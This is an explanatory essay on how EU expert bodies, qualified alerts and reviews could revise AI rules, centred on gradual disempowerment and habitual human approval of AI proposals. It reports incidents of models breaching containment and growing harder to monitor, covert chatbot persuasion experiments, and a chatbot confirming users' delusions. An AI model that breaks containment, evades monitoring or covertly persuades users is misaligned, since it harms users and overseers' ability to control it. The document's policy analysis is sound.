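# Scientific panels and expert alerts as triggers for revising AI rules

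## How an expert warning could change an AI rule

Several governments now have laws on how companies may build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in June 2024. Lawmakers write such laws from what they know at the time, and AI has changed a great deal since 2024. Governments have also appointed groups of experts to follow the technology and warn of its dangers. One of these dangers is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over roles that people used to fill. It is unclear whether the experts would notice such a loss, and whether their warning would lead anyone to rewrite a rule.

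### What a rule takes for granted

Some rules require AI systems to have a protective disposition, meaning a behaviour that keeps people in control. Suppose a law requires every AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a bank account) to ask for a person's approval before it spends money or deletes data. The rule works only if the requests are few enough for a person to read, the person understands them, and the agent accurately describes what it is about to do. If one office manager oversees forty agents that send her six hundred requests a day, she will soon approve them by habit. Her approval will then no longer control what the agents do, even though they all still obey the law.

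The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, lists human oversight among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, a class that includes software for sorting job applications and scoring exams. These requirements were postponed and will bind stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, when the Act will be almost three and a half years old, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote.

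Age matters here because many risks of agents appear only where people use them, and keep changing as the agents learn. Yet the Act relies largely on what companies report before a product reaches the market, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. A system that changes after sale may need a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification", which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This provision doesn't address the office manager's case, in which the rule no longer fits the systems and a new assessment of any one of her agents would find nothing wrong.

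*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes what lawyers call the "pacing problem": legal responses to new technology tend to come late and so do little good. But there are also established ways to update the law, through amendment, repeal and reinterpretation.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general" even when the technology is very new. It warns that premature rules can lock in early designs and stifle experiments, while general rules last. Contract law, for example, has absorbed one invention after another with little change. The argument has some merit. A duty to keep agents under effective human control would hold up better than a duty to ask for approval when one person has forty agents. But someone would still have to say what effective control means in that situation. The AI Act already has similarly general wording,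 since companies' evaluations of their models have to match the "state of the art", and *Regulating AI Agents* expects this to be hard to enforce unless regulators get timely information about what agents can do. General wording reduces the need for amendments, but applying it still requires people who know the current facts.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) is a scheme for grading countries' AI policies, with separate marks for monitoring the technology and for updating the rules. A policy earns the top mark for monitoring if it includes early warning systems for emerging risks. The top mark for review requires that specific technological advances trigger a review of the policy. A country could therefore get full marks for monitoring without having any process for acting on what it finds.

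### Who does what in the EU

Many of the AI Act's rules concern systems with a particular use, such as hiring. Others concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots and agents. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 90* reproduces the legal definition, which depends on whether a model "displays significant generality".

The European Commission is the EU's executive and proposes its laws. Its AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the AI Act consistently. The elected European Parliament and the Council can amend the Act if they agree on a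 text. The Commission can change some parts by itself, within limits that Parliament and the Council set in advance.

### Assessment, advice, alert and trigger

An expert body is a group whose members are chosen for their expertise and who inform public decisions but cannot make or change law. One example is the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission on request or on its own initiative. In November 2026 it published advice on AI and human agency in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Expert bodies share their knowledge in several forms, and the form largely determines how the reader has to respond.

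An assessment is a periodic report on the state of the evidence. It addresses governments in general and requires no decision from any of them. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI exists to produce such reports. The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records that the General Assembly heard a briefing on the panel in June 2026. If the panel reported that people in many countries were handing more and more decisions to AI, a minister could act on the finding, quote it in a speech or ignore it.

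Technical advice is narrower, consisting of test and research findings that an AI safety institute shares with its government, developers or the public. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. An institute might discover that its testers can get round a new model's safeguards in an afternoon, and tell the developer before the release.

The EU's scientific panel, a group of sixty independent experts that advises the AI Office and national authorities, can go further and send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do this when, for example, it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". A model that had repeatedly broken out of its developer's test environment might qualify.

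A trigger is an event that, by law or settled practice, obliges an authority to consider acting. A date can be a trigger. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess each year whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending, even if no expert has raised a concern. A qualified alert is also a trigger, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receipt of a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. In both cases the duty is only to consider acting, so the AI Office may close the alert and the Commission may conclude that the lists need no change.

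An expert assessment does not by itself trigger the revision of an AI rule. It would become a trigger, even with the same text, if, for example, a parliament bound itself to debate each new edition and decide whether its AI law was still adequate.

### Enforcement and revision

An expert warning can lead to a good deal of enforcement without changing any rule. Enforcement applies an existing rule to a particular company or model, while revision changes the rule itself, at any level from guidance and codes of practice up to the statute.

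The EU used enforcement to respond to loss-of-control incidents in 2026, in which people could no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. After several such incidents, the AI Office sent requests for information to two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the scientific panel contributed questions. The Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel had held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October, and the Commission described the panel's part in the questions on 25 November, so expert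 input contributed to action against named companies within about seven weeks. The companies' answers may eventually persuade someone that the Act has a gap, but closing it would require a separate procedure.

The best recent example of a revision is the ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2026 the European Commission published its first yearly review of the Act's two lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. Its staff had consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from companies, associations and individuals, and sorted 3,791 AI incidents that the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development had logged between January 2024 and May 2025. Most member states that took part saw no need to change the list of banned practices, but the Commission still reported a potential gap. The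 Act's existing ban on AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour did not cover nudifiers, because they do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

In July 2026 Parliament and Council added the missing prohibition through an amending law, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Selling the same nudifier could therefore fall outside the Act's list of banned practices in November but breach the Act in December. Enforcement could not have produced that change, because the Act had no such ban to enforce in November.

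The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, six months before the review came out, so the review should not be credited with the ban. The scientific panel could not have contributed to the review, because the Commission announced the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Revision does not always increase protection, since the same law delayed the high-risk duties, including human oversight, by sixteen months.

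### The argument in five steps

The hope that expert warnings can keep AI rules current rests on an argument with five premises.

1. Experts can detect the new danger.
2. They can agree to say so.
3. Their warning reaches someone with the power to act.
4. That authority responds.
5. The response changes the rule.

If all five hold, the law comes to cover a danger that its drafters did not foresee. In the office manager's case, detection fails if nobody collects figures on how often people refuse an agent's request, because habitual approval produces no incident to log. Even if a few researchers have the figures, their colleagues may read them as a sign that the agents have become more reliable, and the group then says nothing or hedges too much to warn anyone. A clear warning can still go to an office that has no authority over the rule. If it reaches the right office, the officials there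 may doubt it or have more urgent business. They may also respond forcefully by fining a company whose approval screens were misleading, but leave the duty to ask for approval unchanged.

People who plan for floods and storms think about warnings in much the same way. *Early warning system*, a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four parts: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. A failure in any one of them could cause the whole system to fail. The comparison is limited because a flood warning has succeeded once people reach high ground, whereas a warning about an outdated rule also needs a legislature or regulator to act on it.

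Research on war shows how much can go wrong after someone detects a threat. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why foreign-policy makers accept some warnings of coming violence but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Much of their answer, as their title suggests, is that a warning has to persuade someone, and being right may not be enough.

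A single weak step can make it unlikely that a real danger leads to a changed rule. The overall chance is the chance that experts detect the danger, multiplied by the chance that they agree to say so once they have detected it, and so on through all five steps. If every step succeeds four times in five, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If four steps succeed 95 per cent of the time and the other only 10 per cent, the sequence succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and making the four good steps perfect would raise that only to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that improving the experts does little good if the obstacle is the office that receives their warnings.

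If any of the five steps fails, the expert warning will not change the rule, but something else still might. Scandals, elections, court cases and lobbying also change rules, and the nudifier ban became law without any alert from the scientific panel. All five steps can also work when the experts are wrong. A warning about a danger that is not real would then also change the rule, causing the kind of harm from legal overreaction that *Law Proofing the Future* warns about.

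## What disempowerment is and what signs of it can be measured

To detect gradual disempowerment, experts have to know what would count as a sign of it. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which defines people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In the paper's scenario, AI systems improve step by step, and companies, governments and individuals each hand over work to them because they are cheaper or better at it. Together these choices could leave humanity with almost no say over its future, although nobody plans this and no AI system has to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, and could even end in extinction if people lost the means to feed themselves.

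### Why institutions might stop serving people

People steer institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the less visible influence people have because institutions cannot function without them. A company needs workers and customers, a custom needs people to practise it, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks willing to do their part. Institutions that treat these people too badly tend to fail, so even selfish owners and rulers have some reason to look after them. The value of this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

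AI could weaken people's influence over the economy by replacing workers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most people rely on their earnings to buy things. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved on to other tasks, but AI may be able to do those as well. If people lose their wages, producers have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. People who expect AI to take over an occupation will also stop training for it, which speeds up the takeover.

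Ideas in a culture have so far needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write much of what people read and increasingly exchange ideas with each other, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it.

A government that gets most of its revenue from oil depends less on its citizens' taxes and can more easily give them less say in politics. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies might do the same. Automated police forces and armies would also contain fewer people who could refuse an order.

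Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to the others, so a healthy state may not be able to correct a bad economy, or the other way round. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and friendlier laws then bring them more profit. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it replaces the lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

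The stage that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment is hard to detect because the statistics that governments usually watch may look good. People may be richer than ever, crime may fall and elections may take place on schedule, while the share of decisions that people actually make keeps shrinking.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It describes human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), and reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have also lost any realistic way to regain their influence. An expert body would therefore need to find out how much influence people have now and whether they could recover what they have lost. A score on this scale depends on a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter, and it doesn't show who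 has the influence.

### An invented example: the benefits ministries

Suppose several countries pass a law requiring AI assistants to get an official's approval for every decision on welfare benefits. Three companies supply nearly all the assistants. Within five years, the officials approve almost everything the assistants propose. Human approval has become a formality, and in practice the assistants decide who gets a disability payment, even though no model has broken a rule and every decision carries an official's name.

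Disempowerment differs from the loss of control in the 2026 incidents, where people could not reliably direct or stop a particular system. In the example, the ministries can switch off their assistants whenever they like, although they may no longer have the staff to do the work by hand. If an assistant instead kept cancelling payments after the ministry had told it to stop, engineers could look for a faulty system and the moment it went wrong. Terms in this field are unsettled, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "gradual loss of control" for much the same scenario. It describes the risk as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event.

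The officials in the example lost their influence because they had too many cases and the proposals usually looked right, not because anyone seized power. It would have been a seizure of power if a minister had secretly made the assistants reject claims from districts that voted against her. Investigators could then look for an order and for someone who benefited from it.

Over-reliance on a chatbot is another, separate problem. A man who can't answer a text message without asking a chatbot has lost some control over his own life, but this may not affect the ministry's decisions, and the officials who make them may never use a chatbot at home.

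### Is it a separate danger?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't pursue what people want, or end with a few people holding power over the rest. He points out that people will still own capital when they no longer earn wages, and AI can invest it for them. If they have the money, they will also decide which culture sells. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power to AI systems that faithfully served them and warned them of what was coming. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

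Ownership may protect people less than Davidson expects. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. One of the paper's authors replied in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even giving every person a fully loyal AI representative might not solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. For example, two neighbouring powers in an arms race might send brilliant AI diplomats who find a way to stop it, or who find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The author was uncertain, and said the crux was whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together, which nobody has the evidence to settle yet.

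Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence while a small elite keeps it. Government ministries would look much the same beforehand whether or not an elite kept its influence, so an early warning system doesn't have to determine which outcome is coming.

Two of Davidson's other objections matter more for detection. He argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good thing, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If the assistants judge disability claims more accurately than tired officials did, claimants may be better off, and an expert body that only counted the decisions made by AI would raise a false alarm. He also suggests leaving much of the work until later, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. But they can respond only if they notice the change, and prosperity may hide it, which is a good reason to start measuring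 now. Davidson sketches a future in which most people prefer AI systems that play down the danger and ignore rigorous studies of it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes the gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted and paying too little attention to its social setting. Even if very capable models are on the market, a court ruling or a strike could keep them out of a benefits office for years. Measures of what AI can do are therefore a poor substitute for measures of what people have handed over to it.

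### What Claude conversations show

The largest body of direct evidence concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anthropic presented the results in *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026).

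Under the study's definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone who loves a local forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, then send a text that doesn't express her view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered, because he still gets where he wants to go.

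A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such harm. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. In a check, over 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of the human raters' grades. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grade of moderate passes even if the human chose mild or severe. The first filter kept almost 90 per cent of the moderate and severe cases.

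Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

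Signs of actual harm were even rarer. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. They had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values in another 0.018 per cent, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret what they did.

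Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were clearly below average only when users appeared to have acted, or made a value judgement, against their own values. An expert body that relied on complaints would therefore miss most of what the study found.

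The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Better models may also have given people fewer technical failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the rated sample. The rise justifies repeating the measurement, but it doesn't establish that Claude's users are losing influence.

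The study's approach works well for monitoring chatbots but poorly for monitoring ministries. It covers one company's consumer product and treats each conversation in isolation, so it can't follow a person over months. The benefits officials would hardly appear in its data. Even if they did, a transcript of an official approving a sensible proposal would look harmless, because the problem comes from thousands of such approvals taken together.

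Sharma and colleagues suggest how harm to individuals could become harm to society. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone. If work done with AI systematically departs from what people value, more and more of the economy and culture will too. Their data don't test this hypothesis.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) takes a more mathematical approach but has a similar limit. It studies a person who takes advice from an AI, and defines the person's disempowerment at time t, Dis_t, as what they could have attained at the start minus what they can attain given the actual course of events. Any measure of the adviser's power must equal zero if its messages have no effect, which rules out blaming the AI for ordinary bad luck. But calculating the number for a real person would require knowing what that person could have achieved without the advice,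 and adding up such numbers wouldn't show who decides benefit claims.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Chatbots could also change what people want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI's advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly, and human experts who had been coached could match it when it had to write at human speed and length.

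People seldom ask a chatbot to argue against their political views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to slow influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

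Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions normally vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no sign that AI is as persuasive outside research studies as it is within them.

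This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly reverse its users' views on a political issue within a couple of months. It is weaker evidence about slower change. If each further eight weeks added 0.034, the covert chatbot would need about 85 weeks to match the open conversation, but the effect could just as well level off or fade. The experiment covered only one policy, and it pushed each person away from their own starting view, so shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out across the population. A popular chatbot that leaned the same way with everyone could have a larger effect on the overall balance of opinion, even with the same small effect on each user.

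More importantly, the main mechanism of gradual disempowerment doesn't need persuasion. The benefits officials may hold the same opinions about welfare as they did five years earlier, but they have lost influence because those opinions no longer affect the decisions.

### Proposed indicators for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed material comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI have become. For politics, they would track the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation,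 as a rough sign of whether people can still understand their laws. They would also watch for AI in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying.

Somebody would still have to collect these proposed statistics, and some would be hard to define. If an executive asks an AI for three options and picks the one it recommends, someone compiling the statistics could reasonably attribute the decision to either of them. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, and when that loss becomes critical. Until someone answers these questions, an expert body could report that AI's share of decisions had doubled, but not whether this was dangerous.

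Another sign would be that an institution could no longer do its work without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) lists observable indicators of this and models institutions that lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year. At that rate a ministry would keep about two thirds of its capacity after five years. The paper also tests rates from 3 to 15 per cent, which would leave the ministry with 86 to 44 per cent. The evidence for the 8 per cent figure is weak. One of the two studies cited for it found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15 per cent of their skill a month, and even at the lower rate they would lose about 70 per cent within a year. A ministry could get a better figure by having some officials decide old cases without AI once a year.

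### What would expose the ministries' problem

The obvious statistic is how often officials reject a proposal, but it is ambiguous. Leave aside the good proposals that officials turn down by mistake. The rejection rate is then the assistant's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that officials catch:

rejection rate = error rate × catch rate

Suppose officials in two ministries each reject 0.2 per cent of the assistant's proposed decisions on claims. In the first ministry, the assistant is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time and officials catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong 4 per cent of the time and officials catch only one mistake in twenty, so they wrongly decide 38,000 of every million claims.

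To tell them apart, a ministry could slip proposals with known errors into the officials' queue and count how many they catch, making sure no real claimant is affected. It could also have experienced officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing the assistant's proposals. If their decisions differed from the proposals far more often than colleagues who saw the proposals rejected them, the approvals would be a formality.

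Different organisations would hold the rest of the evidence:

| Data | What they would reveal | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections, edits and time spent on each proposal | Whether officials have time to review, and how this has changed | Each ministry, and perhaps its supplier |
| Officials' success with planted errors | Whether their review catches mistakes | Nobody, until a ministry runs the test |
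| Appeals and their outcomes | Mistakes that reached claimants | Courts and tribunals |
| Number of staff who can decide a claim unaided | Whether the ministry could take the work back | Each ministry |
| Changes in proposals after a model update | Whether one company has shifted decisions in several countries at once | The three companies |

Data on appeals are the easiest of these to obtain, because courts already record them. But many people who are wrongly refused a benefit never appeal. And if tribunals began to use the same assistants, their judgments would no longer be an independent check. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of spread from one institution to another.

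A single ministry whose rejection rate fell could reasonably conclude that its assistant had improved. The pattern would look more suspicious if rejections fell in several countries at once while officials went on missing planted errors. To detect this pattern, an expert body would need comparable figures from all the ministries and update records from all three companies. Its members would still have to judge whether claimants were worse off, and could be wrong. Whether the EU's scientific panel could raise such a case under the AI Act is a separate legal question. The ministries have little reason to publish figures that embarrass them, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep their records private. Without a duty to run the tests and share the results, they might never produce the most revealing data in the table.

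## The qualified alert under the EU AI Act

The qualified alert is the most formal way for the EU's scientific panel to bring evidence of a danger to the AI Office. The law specifies who may send an alert and how soon the AI Office must deal with it, but it gives the panel no right to any particular response, or even to an explanation.

### Two grounds

Under the European Commission's text of Article 90, the panel may send an alert on either of two grounds, one of which is "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It would be an easy case if some members learned that a model on sale throughout the EU could take over the control software of waterworks. They could name the model, describe the harm and list several countries where it could happen. Article 90 doesn't explain how concrete a less obvious danger would have to be.

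The other ground for an alert is that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk". The legal definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must be able to spread at scale and must affect the EU market significantly, either because the models reach many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic).

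The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission that its model has high impact capabilities. Above 10²⁵ operations, where these capabilities are presumed, this is easy to check, so an alert on the second ground is most useful for models below that line. If a company used a more efficient method to train an equally powerful model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the presumption wouldn't apply and the company might decide it had nothing to report. Panel members who had tested the model could then tell the AI Office that it had high impact capabilities.

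An alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a point of contact at the model's provider. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative. Suspicion is enough, and the panel doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a rule, but every alert must concern a particular provider's model.

### The sixty experts

The Commission chooses the panel's members. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) advertised sixty places, the most allowed under the regulation on the panel that the Commission adopted in March 2025. Applications opened on 16 June 2025 and closed that September. More than eight months later, the Commission announced the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

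The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Most of these areas are technical, such as cyberattacks, the security of AI companies and the measurement of computing power. Economic impact analysis, loss of control and "risks to society" appear only as items within broader areas. A political scientist who studies how ministries lose the ability to do their own work could have applied, but would have had to present this research as, for example, evaluating a model's impacts.

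The panel should also have one to three members from each EU member state and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area. Citizens of these thirty countries must make up at least four fifths of the panel. They hold 49 of the sixty places on the European Commission's list, one more than the minimum. Every one of these countries except Liechtenstein has at least one member, and seven EU member states have three. The eleven members from elsewhere include Canadians, Americans, Britons and a Chinese citizen. Where two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission gave preference to the underrepresented gender.

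In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional society for computing, warned that the limit of three could keep out rare expertise found only in certain regions. The final regulation allows exceptions where the country rule would leave gaps in the panel's knowledge. The Commission selected no one beyond the limit, but its list doesn't include the applicants it turned away.

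Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They recommend a chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints. The first panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës. Under Article 68, members may not seek or take instructions from anyone.

The conflict-of-interest rules became looser between the draft and the final text. The draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in an AI provider, according to the *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation. The final text bars members from working for a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including those of close family. The declarations are public and cover jobs, consultancy and research funding over the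 past five years, as well as current investments.

A professor whose laboratory once took a grant from an AI company can join the panel if she declares the grant. The ICCL wanted a declared conflict to disqualify the applicant. That would have made the panel's independence easier to defend, but a ban on all "other interests" could have excluded many of the people who know the models best. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise for past grants. It is less convincing for a member who holds shares in a company whose model the panel might report, and the final text doesn't expressly forbid such shareholdings.

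### From suspicion to decision

Under the European Commission's regulation on the panel, members may start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, without the AI Office's permission. This is the panel's most valuable freedom, because an office with other priorities can't keep a subject off the agenda by not asking about it.

The members in the waterworks case might first want to hear from outsiders, such as engineers who run the control systems. If at least three members ask, the chair may request a hearing from the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Publication would give the developer early notice of a possible alert, so members who want to keep their suspicions private may prefer to skip the hearing.

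The panel then votes on whether to send the alert. The final regulation requires a simple majority of all members, so 31 of the 60 must be in favour even if some don't vote. The Commission's draft had set a higher threshold, a qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) objected that this could cause deadlock and long deliberations, and that it was unnecessary because an alert doesn't automatically lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk.

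The panel's rules of procedure could make an alert easier or harder to approve. They must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", which normally means that a text passes unless enough members object by a deadline. They may also add more specific steps for alerts. The panel adopts the rules by majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement, so the AI Office, which receives the alerts, has a say in how the panel votes on them. The rules must be public. The European Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, had the members' names, biographies and declarations but not the rules, so it is unclear whether they add anything to the regulation or how a member's silence would count towards the 31.

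Once the alert passes, the panel submits it through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it there. The AI Office's two-week period for deciding starts only when the alert is complete. The Office can ask for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. If the waterworks alert arrives on 1 March, the AI Office asks for test logs on 12 March, and the panel sends them on 26 March, the deadline moves from 15 March to 9 April. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office can ask, so the deadline is less strict than it looks, though such requests will often be sensible because an alert may rest on a few members' experiments.

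Before the AI Office launches any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93, it must inform the AI Board. The secretariat then appoints a panel member as rapporteur, or lead, and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure.

### What the AI Office can do next

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers in Articles 91 to 93 as a sequence designed to escalate.

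In most cases, the European Commission would probably respond to a qualified alert by first asking the company questions. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request documents and any other information it needs to check whether the company is complying. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent.

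The next step is testing. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert" on the first ground. The Office must consult the AI Board first. In the waterworks case, testers could check whether the model can take over the software.

For these tests, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. This matters when a company might be tempted to hide a risk, because a developer that could watch the tests could prepare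 for the next ones. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a new selection procedure. The people who raised the suspicion could therefore be the ones who test it. They know the subject, but they may also want to be proved right. The Commission has to consider whether an evaluator can still do their work for the panel impartially, and take them off that work if not. A developer can challenge an evaluator's independence or expertise, though the rules don't specifically cover someone who voted for the alert.

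Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a company to comply with its existing duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level, so an alert can't lead directly to one. If, during a structured dialogue, a company with a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and close the case.

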